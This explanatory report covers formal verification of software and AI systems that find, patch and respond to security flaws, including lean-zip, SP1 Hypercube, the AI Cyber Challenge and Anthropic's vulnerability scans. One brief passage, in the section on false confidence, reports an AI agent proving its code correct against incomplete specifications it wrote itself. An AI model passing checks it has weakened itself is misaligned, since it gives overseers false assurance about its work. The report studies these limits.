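The other flaw was in the archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's header to find out how much data follows. The parser didn't compare the stated size with the size of the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. Heartbleed also came from trusting a length supplied by the sender, though it leaked data instead of causing a crash.

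Neither flaw contradicts the theorem, because no one had proved anything about the parser, and every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works. The post's author compares this with a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, whose tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

The round-trip theorem probably contributed little to the Lean code's impressive lack of memory flaws. Lean's language rules prevent most such flaws whether or not anyone proves a theorem, and the agent attributed the result to those rules. The fuzzing was also a poor test of the theorem, because it mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and a decompressor might return the wrong data without causing either.

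### Fifty-one of 62 instructions

In lean-zip the theorems were sound, but people thought they covered more than they did. Theorem statements can also be wrong. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. To do this, it imitates a RISC-V processor, a design with a public standard. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 of the processor's instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V description.

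Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 instructions. Three of the others had no theorem, and six that load data from memory had unfinished proofs. Four of these six also had the wrong specification. They were supposed to load two or four bytes, but their theorems described loading one, so finishing the proofs would have established the wrong behaviour.

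One theorem had a complete proof but proved nothing about the instruction, because a copying error made it assume that the same flag was both 0 and 1. Lean was right to accept the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. The instruction turned out to be correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone had fixed the error.

The last of the 11 was a jump instruction with a real bug. Under the standard, the instruction adds two numbers, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and continues from that address. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue from 1000. SP1 didn't clear the bit, so it checked whether 1001 was a multiple of 4 and crashed because it wasn't. The theorem assumed that the uncleared sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded exactly the inputs that caused the crash.

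The standard RISC-V conformance tests found this bug. It was fairly mild, since compilers rarely produce such jumps and the bug could stop a valid program from running but couldn't make SP1 certify a false result. Succinct fixed it in the next release. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare each one with the standard, and the agent found the empty theorem and the wrong specifications.

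Gunton credits the company with publishing many of its assumptions, but he also found its announcement misleading in places. Readers would have had to go through dozens of theorem statements to discover that the number was 51.

### Where a specification can come from

The RISC-V case benefited from an official standard in a precise, machine-readable form, but most standards are written in ordinary prose. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal version of the DEFLATE standard in Coq and found the original hard to read and confusing in several ways. Senjak checked the formal version by testing it on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files that researchers use to compare compression methods.

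Existing tests are another source. A test might check that the word "hello" survives compression and decompression, and an author can generalise this to all data, which gives lean-zip's main theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning tests into proofs in a joint project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. Tests are useful because developers have already agreed with them. But they cover only what those developers thought to check, and an AI system can generalise a test in the wrong direction.

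When someone rewrites a program, the old version can serve as the specification for the new one. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool, rocq-dove, that reads a program written in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. Nobody has to write a specification for each program, so the method could extend to very large amounts of code. However, a translation that meets this specification also keeps the old program's mistakes, so a faithful translation of OpenSSL 1.0.1 would still contain the Heartbleed bug.

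De Moura suggests a variation that avoids inherited bugs. People and an AI system first write a slow program simple enough to be obviously right. The AI system then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same output. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining value. Such a program is easier to read than a logical formula, and people can run it on examples. The method works less well when nobody knows a simple program for the task, or when many different outputs would be acceptable.

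### Testing the specification

A specification's author can test it on answers known to be right or wrong. For the input [2, 1], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2] and reject [ ], [1], [2, 1] and [1, 1, 2]. A specification that only requires the output to be in order would wrongly accept [ ], [1] and [1, 1, 2], so these tests would reveal the gap.

For sorting whole numbers, a proof can go further and exclude every wrong answer by showing that no input has two acceptable outputs:

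Spec(*x*, *y*) *and* Spec(*x*, *z*) ⟹ *y* = *z*

A specification that requires only ordered output fails this check, because it accepts both [ ] and [1] for the same input. The author should also prove that every legal input has at least one acceptable output, since a specification that accepts nothing would pass the uniqueness check too. Similarly, checking that some real situation satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions would have caught the empty theorem in SP1.

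These checks can't detect a specification that consistently requires the wrong thing, such as descending order. Many programs also shouldn't be required to have a unique correct output. DEFLATE, for example, allows many compressed forms of the same data, so an author would instead have to prove that particular bad outputs are impossible.

Another method is to break the program deliberately. If someone changes a sorting program so that it drops repeated values and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the program to keep them. DeepMind's team did something similar when it put two old bugs back into its Signal test program. An agent could make thousands of such changes with little effort, but some won't affect anything that matters, and someone has to work out which.

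Ordinary tests are still useful after a proof, as the SP1 jump instruction shows. Vaughan (2026) describes a process for AI-written security software in which a prover checks the code. The code must then give the right answers on official examples and work with existing programs such as OpenSSL. Separate tools measure whether its running time leaks secrets, and a person reviews the specification at the end. If any stage fails, the agent goes back to the code.

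That review is easier when the person has little to read. Gunton recommends a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, because it is hard to tell what dozens of small statements guarantee together. He also wants developers to record exactly which versions of the program and the standard the proofs apply to, and to rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.

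De Moura adds that AI systems could explain formal specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. This would help many users, but if the same AI system wrote the specification, its explanation may repeat any misunderstanding in it. Reviewers may also disagree about what a medical device or a voting system should do. A formal specification makes such a disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to settle it.

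### Recovering the requirements of old software

These methods all assume that somebody knows, or can find out, what the program is for. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a post advising charities on funding software security, argues that nobody knows this for much old software. The requirements for such software are "latent folklore knowledge", scattered across emails, bug reports and social media posts that an AI agent may never see. Even the people who operate the software may not know everything it does or is meant to do. The post therefore calls it foolish to pay a few companies to generate verified replacements for popular programs. It names Mike Dodds as one of the people working on how to recover and check such requirements, a problem it calls enormous.

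The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied in the comments that this problem won't matter much in the long run. Part of his answer is end-to-end verification, which means proving one theorem about the whole system instead of separate theorems about its parts. People then have to get only the outermost statement right. Suppose a telephone directory program sorts its entries and then searches them, and the theorem is that if a name is in the directory, the program finds the number. If the internal specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, an empty list satisfies it. The proof of the theorem then fails, because an empty list would lose the name. CryptoProver's internal specifications had the same protection.

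Chlipala then argues for making the verified system as large as possible, so that more of the specifications are internal to it. His example is the control software for one process in a nuclear power station, designed decades ago by engineers whose expertise is no longer available. Reconstructing what that component must do would be dangerous. He expects AI to redesign the whole station instead, starting from the simpler goal of producing electricity safely.

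Another commenter makes a more modest version of the argument. Nobody can fully specify the Linux operating system, but it is easy to state that no program inside a sandbox may write to a file outside it. If someone proves this about the whole machine, the specification doesn't have to describe the details of Linux. The commenter admits that this proof is useless by itself. A sandbox that refuses to run anything would satisfy the same statement. One would also have to show that the secured system otherwise behaves almost exactly like ordinary Linux, which again makes the old program part of the specification.

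End-to-end proofs answer part of the post's objection, but they can't recover a requirement missing from the main theorem. If some pharmacies depend on a hospital system printing prescriptions in a particular format, but nobody has written this down, a verified replacement could drop that format without any proof failing.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon people can replace whole systems. The post lists reasons why owners are slow even to update them, including rules on medical devices, the need to work with other companies' equipment, and services that can't stop running. Redesigning a power station would take much longer than updating its software. Chlipala may be right about the distant future, but for the next several years most owners will need to keep old behaviour that nobody has fully described.

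It is less clear how well AI systems can infer unstated requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older versions of well-known libraries containing 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. In code review, the model found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and 20 when researchers supplied the relevant rule. When it wrote informal correctness proofs instead, it found eight without being given the rule and all 21 with it.

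Some of this difference must come from the hint, because stating the broken rule also tells the model where to look. The results still suggest that not knowing the requirement was a large part of the difficulty. Newer models are better at inferring requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs without a hint, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may account for part of this improvement, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs when asked. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

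Those libraries also have readable code and clear purposes. An agent would have less information to work from with an old payroll system whose rules came from a long-expired union agreement.

### Chlipala's argument about subversion

Chlipala has a further reason to think that specifications can be simpler than people fear. It might seem that a security specification has to list every possible attack. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, he argues that describing what the program should do is enough to rule out a whole class of them. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

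1. A specification forbids at least one thing that a program could do. Call it BAD.
2. Suppose an attacker can send an input that makes the system run any code the attacker chooses.
3. The attacker could then choose code that does BAD.
4. So there is an input on which the system violates its specification.
5. But someone has proved that the system meets the specification on every input, so no such attack exists.

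His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might be as weak as "the output is always positive". An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it return zero, so a proof of even this weak requirement rules out such an attack. Whoever writes the specification doesn't have to mention buffer overflows or any other technique, including those nobody has invented yet.

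The argument is valid, and it is a real advantage over testing, but it requires the proof to describe the system as it actually runs. In lean-zip's main theorem, compression and decompression are mathematical functions, which have no memory to overwrite. So the theorem was true even though the program ran on a runtime with a buffer overflow, the sort of flaw attackers use to inject code. A proof about machine code, like the one for Signal, comes much closer to what Chlipala needs, but it still depends on the processor model.

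The attacker's code must also be able to affect something the specification covers. Suppose the adding service keeps a log of its users in a separate component that can't change the sums. An attacker who took over that component could steal the log without making the service return zero. Chlipala says that if an attacker overwrites data, either the data wasn't important or changing it gives the attacker a simple way to violate the specification. But data that the specification doesn't cover, such as this log, can still be very important to users.

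A specification can also rule out complete control but allow lesser attacks. Under the requirement that outputs be positive, an attacker could still make the service answer 2 + 2 with 5. A stronger specification would prevent this, so the author still needs to write a good one, though Chlipala's argument makes that job easier.

Sometimes the design itself permits the harm. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software for cryptocurrency projects, describes how an attacker took $292 million from a project called KelpDAO in April 2026. The contract that released the money had passed an audit and did exactly what its designers intended, so proving that it followed its design wouldn't have stopped the theft.

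### Side channels

The argument has its clearest exception in side channels, which reveal secrets through something other than a program's output, such as how long it runs. Consider a program that checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the correct answer, so it meets the specification "accept the right password and reject all others". But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, and an attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this changes the number of guesses needed from as many as

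26<sup>8</sup> ≈ 209 billion to at most 26 × 8 = 208

In practice the attacker would have to repeat each guess to average out random delays, but the attack would still be easy. It doesn't subvert the program, so Chlipala's argument doesn't apply to it. He acknowledges this, and gives preventing timing leaks as an example of a requirement that authors may overlook.

An author who does think of timing can specify it. The requirement compares two runs of the program that have the same public input *x* but different secrets *s* and *t*:

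time(*s*, *x*) = time(*t*, *x*)

If this is true for all secrets, the running time reveals nothing about them. De Moura imagines an AI system that rewrites an encryption library and introduces a branch that depends on the key. He says tests and code review would miss the leak, but a proof attempt would catch it instantly. He is too pessimistic about tests, since the process Vaughan describes includes tools made to detect such leaks. But he is right that a proof could cover cases these tools' measurements miss.

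A proof that software doesn't leak secrets through timing needs a machine model that includes timing, and real processors are complicated. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, used traces left by instructions that a processor had started in advance and then abandoned. A proof based on a model that omitted those instructions could have been valid and still missed the leak. Likewise, a proof can cover power use or radio emissions only if the model includes them.

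### False confidence

Having AI write the specifications as well as the proofs would save even more labour, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that it could give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Andronick and Klein worked on the original seL4 proof and now run Proofcraft, which sells expert verification, so they have some interest in the matter. The SWE-PROOF tests described earlier support their warning, however, because the agent in those tests could prove its code correct against incomplete specifications that it had written itself.

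In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, the software writer Hillel Wayne finds that AI-written specifications mostly contain obvious properties and leave out the subtle ones that make formal methods valuable. An obvious property of a bank account is that a withdrawal larger than the balance fails. But suppose the balance is £100 and two people each ask for £80 at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before it deducts either amount, both succeed and the balance falls to −£60. Wayne says AI systems are particularly weak at specifying properties that fail because of such timing, or because of events several steps apart.

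Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems write specifications separately from how well they write proofs. *Verus-SpecGym* tests whether agents can turn 581 informal programming problems into formal specifications for Rust. In *VeriAct*, Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026) question the high pass rates reported earlier for AI-written specifications of Java programs, because a specification can pass a verifier without being correct or complete.

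AI-written specifications can still help find bugs, even when they are weak. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a project, writes its own specifications and proves them with almost no human involvement. On three existing projects, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But it would be dangerous to treat the theorems as evidence that the autopilot is safe, because nobody has established what they leave out.

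Human experts also overestimate what their proofs cover. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more bugs in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson sells testing tools, and the report doesn't say whether the bugs contradicted the theorems or were outside them. Given what happened with lean-zip and SP1, they were more likely outside them. *Cryspen Series* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, reports five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen replied with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

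Wayne, who joined Antithesis in 2026, describes proof and testing as different trade-offs (Antithesis, 2026) and rejects the idea that proof is simply a more advanced form of testing. A proof covers every input but often describes a simplified version of the system, while a test runs the real system on few inputs.

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes using AI to build formal models of two widely used libraries for Raft, a method that keeps records identical across several computers. Engineers can check whether a model matches the software through trace validation, which means recording what the real program does and checking that the model allows every step. A mismatch means that either the model or the program is wrong, and that theorems about the model may not apply to the program. Trace validation covers only recorded runs, so a model could pass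 and still differ from the software during a rare network failure.

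## How well do AI systems find flaws, repair them and respond to attacks?

Most software has no specification to prove it against, so its defenders look for flaws and repair them one at a time. AI agents are now very good at finding flaws. By early November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, but Anthropic knew of only 629 that maintainers had patched. Most of this gap comes from the steps between suspecting a flaw and repairing it.

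### From a suspicion to a patch

Most automated systems follow the same six steps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic carries out the early steps with Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026 only to selected partners and open-source developers.

1. Choose a target. The model scores each file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets 5. Separate agents start on the files with the highest scores.
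2. Form a suspicion. Each agent reads its file and looks for a way to make the code misbehave.
3. Reproduce the failure. The agent runs the program in a container with no internet access and tries to trigger the flaw. It then reports either that it found nothing or how to reproduce what it found.
4. Judge the severity. A second agent decides whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue, and human experts check the most serious ones.
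5. Write a patch. An AI system or a maintainer changes the code, and someone has to check that the change works.
6. Report the flaw, privately at first, so that maintainers can repair it before attackers learn of it. This often comes before the patch.

How a system describes a suspected flaw affects the later steps. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given several functions at once tend to concentrate on some and overlook others, and that they often invent line numbers. Its agents therefore examine one function at a time and describe a suspected flaw by what the surrounding code does. In the paper's example, a library for PNG images transforms a row of pixels and then copies it into memory without checking that there is enough room. One agent checks whether anything earlier in the program prevents the problem, and another tries to build an image that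 triggers it.

They count a place *v* in a program as vulnerable only under a strict condition:

*v* is vulnerable ⟺ some input makes the program crash at *v* on every run

The crash has to come from a sanitizer, a set of checks that a compiler adds to a program to catch memory errors as they happen. This nearly eliminates false alarms. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 memory flaws that an earlier model had found with a sanitizer, and all 112 were real.

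But many serious flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's scans also found a way to log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password, and the program ran normally throughout. To recognise such a flaw, an agent has to know what the program should not allow, so the missing specification is a problem here too.

### What AI adds to older tools

Defenders already had two kinds of automated tool, fuzzers and static analysers. Fuzzers run a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. Static analysers examine code without running it, and they tend to produce more false alarms than people can review.

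A fuzzer alters inputs without interpreting the code, so a simple check can stop it. Suppose a file must contain a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of its contents. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) attempts. At 10,000 attempts a second, a fuzzer would need about five days on average to get one altered file past the check. An AI agent can read the code that calculates the checksum and write a short script that produces valid files for the fuzzer to start from.

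An agent can also find a conflict between two pieces of code that are each reasonable on their own. Carlini and colleagues describe one that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice contains each block of pixels. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice yet". Each table entry can hold a number up to 65,535, but the slice counter can go much higher. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is also number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its allocated memory.

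The flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Ordinary videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that alters them is very unlikely to produce one that triggers the flaw. The flaw wasn't very dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

Searching FFmpeg for flaws cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

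### The AI Cyber Challenge

People can measure a search for flaws in two ways:

precision = real flaws among the reports reviewed / reports reviewed

recall = flaws found / flaws present

Researchers can measure a system's precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real, just by checking its reports. To measure recall, the share of existing flaws that it finds, they also need to know how many flaws there are. That is impossible for most real software, so they plant flaws and count how many the system finds.

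DARPA tested how well AI systems find and repair flaws on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark and the download tool curl. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have memorised them. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Late or inaccurate submissions earned less.

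DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". Some reports give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total.

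DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, whether a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle of these. It puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions, so many must have been about the same flaws. Dividing total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives a much higher cost of about $8,300 per patched flaw. This overstates what a single system would need to spend, because seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

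The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the systems patched 11, all in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched.

#### How much of this was AI?

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no AI model, on the same 63 flaws, and it triggered 34. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a complicated structure. The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Most of the 22 were in tasks where the system was told which code had recently changed. Language models could read the change and work out an input that reached the changed code. Two teams used an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it found no flaw in these tasks that the other teams missed.

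The comparison favoured fuzzing because the researchers ran it only on the test programs that could reach a planted flaw, although a different fuzzer or a longer run might have found more. The results suggest that plain fuzzing could have found about half of the flaws, and that AI contributed most where an input had to satisfy complicated rules or reach a particular change.

The teams' ranking is a weaker measure of AI ability than it seems. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Two other leading systems stopped scoring around the time they had to handle Wireshark, whose build produced 47 test programs of about 21 gigabytes each. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably running ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

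Models did poorly when they had to judge a report without reproducing the flaw. The organisers sent out 13 alerts of the kind that static analysis produces, of which 8 were valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by calling every alert valid.

### What the teams did next

All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that hardly anyone else could use them because each depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure. The researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects.

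The team that came fourth has published the most about its later work. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's system, FuzzingBrain, found 28 flaws in the competition, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. The team then ran it on widely used open-source software and, by February 2026, had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36.

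The method was closer to assisted fuzzing than to the Mythos scans. A model wrote the small test programs that feed inputs to each part of a project, and ordinary fuzzers then ran on them, typically for more than 20 hours. The team puts its false positive rate below 5%. Maintainers had confirmed 69% of the reports, and the other 19 may also be correct, since some maintainers had not replied. At least two of the six findings in the printing system CUPS seem, from their names, to concern its fuzzing code rather than the software people use.

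The team's newer system, FuzzingBrain V2, found 36 of the competition's 40 planted flaws in C code. It had easier conditions than the 2025 finalists because it used newer models and its developers could study the competition's results first.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test from August 2026, gave three Anthropic models 77 tasks drawn from 43 projects, each known to contain a flaw. The models could read the code and submit inputs but couldn't run a fuzzer on the graded program, so they had to work out how to cause a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 caused at least one crash in 60 of the tasks. In 13 tasks, none of the three models succeeded. The test counts any crash outside the test program itself, so a model could succeed without finding the original flaw. Stronger models than Opus 4.8 already existed at the time, so the 13 tasks may not have remained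 unsolved for long.

### Are the reports correct?

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used the model Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month these partners found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders can't check most of these results, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to update.

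Anthropic has published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human experts, mostly at outside security firms, had reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real:

precision = 1,587 / 1,752 = 90.6%

Some press reports made the model look far less accurate by comparing confirmed flaws with flagged ones, most of which experts hadn't yet reviewed. The Hacker News (2026) set 1,726 confirmed flaws against the 6,202 flagged, which would suggest that only 28% were real. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) gave the same two numbers without saying how many flaws anyone had reviewed. The 1,726 also seems to cover flaws of every severity, while the 6,202 are only those the model rated high or critical.

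The rate could be higher or lower than 90.6% among the unreviewed reports, because Anthropic didn't choose at random which reports to review first. It also pays the security firms that do the reviewing, and it counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers decide it isn't worth fixing.

#### How serious are the flaws?

Mythos Preview is better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. It had rated all 1,752 reviewed reports high or critical, but reviewers gave only 1,094 (62%) either rating. Carlini and colleagues found much closer agreement in April, when experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

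Maintainers are more sceptical still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the ledger. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own code, though they know better than an outsider whether an attacker could reach a particular function.

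Garrity also doubts Anthropic's precision figure, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But that comparison shows little, since few flaws of any kind had been fixed by then. The 245 withdrawn findings were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, about what one would expect if 91% of the reports were correct. More withdrawals could follow, because maintainers hadn't finished with most entries.

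#### What did the scans miss?

Curl offers rare, limited evidence of recall on real software. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), emphasised the singular in his title, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability. Curl's code had already been heavily scrutinised, so one could have taken this result as a sign that little was left to find.

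Mythos reported only a short list of flaws when it searched curl. After a community effort to look further, curl published a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low. At least one of them, which was 25 years old, must have been in the code when Mythos searched it. A short list of findings from a capable model is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

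High precision doesn't guarantee useful reports either. In an AI scan that Stenberg describes on his blog, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, about the same precision as in Anthropic's scan. But he called the problems trivial, and no user had ever run into most of them. He was considering whether curl should stop taking part.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. On 2 November 2026 it gave these totals, which cover all its models and all severities:

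| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Precision over the reviewed findings had risen slightly, to 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports in all and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched about 12% of the flaws. The first bottleneck is human review, since the firms had examined only a sixth of the candidates. They had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on by that route. Some of these may have been duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

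There are several reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the flaws they knew about:

- Many of the reports were new. Garrity's figures suggest that maintainers had received only about half of them by early September, and they normally have 90 days before the details become public.
- Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.
- Nearly two-thirds of the reports had no independent review, so maintainers first had to work out which ones were real.
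- Many maintainers are volunteers with other work. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The first two reasons mean that 12% understates how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually fix. The others suggest that faster searching alone won't help much. Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. The reviewers wasted their effort on those 18, but an attacker could have found them first. A patch protects only the users who install it, as Heartbleed showed.

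Organisations that search their own code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, can change it themselves and can send updates to users.

### Can AI write the patches too?

Sending a patch with each report could save maintainers time. In the AI Cyber Challenge, agents took 45 minutes on average to write one, but many of the patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues had experts examine patches from two simple agents that used a model from early 2025. All the patches had passed the automatic checks, yet 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were faulty. For the two highest-scoring teams in the competition, 16% and 21% of submitted patches were wrong. Two other teams got more than two-thirds wrong, mostly in bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks.

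Faulty patches often removed the symptom but not its cause. When a program looped endlessly, for example, agents tended to limit the number of iterations without correcting the mistake that kept the loop going. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave some pixels the wrong colour. A maintainer may need as long to find the problem with such a patch as to write a correct one.

Newer models write better code, and companies have turned them into products. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that customers of its tool Claude Security had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These customers were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept the changes. The figure doesn't measure how many proposed patches they rejected or had to rewrite.

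Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a repair agent in October 2025. DeepMind's CodeMender looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it, and a human researcher reviews the patch before it goes to the maintainers. DeepMind said that open-source projects had received 72 security fixes this way in six months. OpenAI's Aardvark watches a project for new changes, tries to trigger any flaw it suspects in a sealed environment and proposes a patch for a person to approve. Neither announcement gave the share of patches that maintainers accepted, which would be the most useful measure:

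acceptance rate = patches that maintainers adopt / patches submitted

A count of adopted patches doesn't show what share of submitted patches maintainers adopt. Seventy-two adopted patches would be an excellent result from 80 submissions but a poor one from 1,000. FuzzingBrain's record doesn't show this share either. Maintainers fixed 36 of the 62 flaws it reported, but the team sent a proposed patch with only some of its reports, and maintainers may have written their own.

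### Responding to live attacks

Once an intruder is inside a network, defenders have to sort through alerts from their monitoring tools, decide which ones indicate an attack, and act, perhaps by isolating a machine or blocking traffic. Success at finding flaws doesn't show that an AI agent can do this well. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had more time than defenders have during an attack, and they never faced an opponent. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, did set machines against one another, but *ATLANTIS* (2025) notes that it used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

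Anthropic's May report describes a real case in which an attacker took over the email account of a bank's customer and made fake phone calls to support a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud and stop the payment. The case shows that such a model can be useful in live defence, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate payments the model flagged, how many frauds it missed, or how much of the work the bank's staff did.

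False alarms are a bigger problem here than in a search for flaws, because nearly all the activity on a network is harmless. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them come from a real attack. An agent that recognises 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless alerts sounds excellent. It would flag about 10 real alerts and 100 harmless ones:

precision = 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

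This is very useful for sorting alerts, because analysts would have 110 to read instead of 10,000. The same error rate would be much worse in an agent that disconnected a machine after every alert it flagged, since it would be wrong ten times out of eleven. An agent searching for memory flaws can run the program again and see whether it crashes, but it can't rerun an intrusion to find out whether an odd login came from a thief or from an employee on holiday.

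Whether an agent with this precision should act also depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, *L* the loss that isolating the machine would prevent and *C* the cost of isolating it, then isolating it is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *p* is 9%, an agent could reasonably isolate an office laptop when that costs £100 and might prevent a £20,000 loss, because 9% of £20,000 is £1,800. It would do better to call a person than to disconnect a hospital's records server when that costs £50,000 and might prevent a £200,000 loss, because 9% of £200,000 is only £18,000. A single accuracy score for "incident response" would not show that the same agent can be good enough for one action and not for another.

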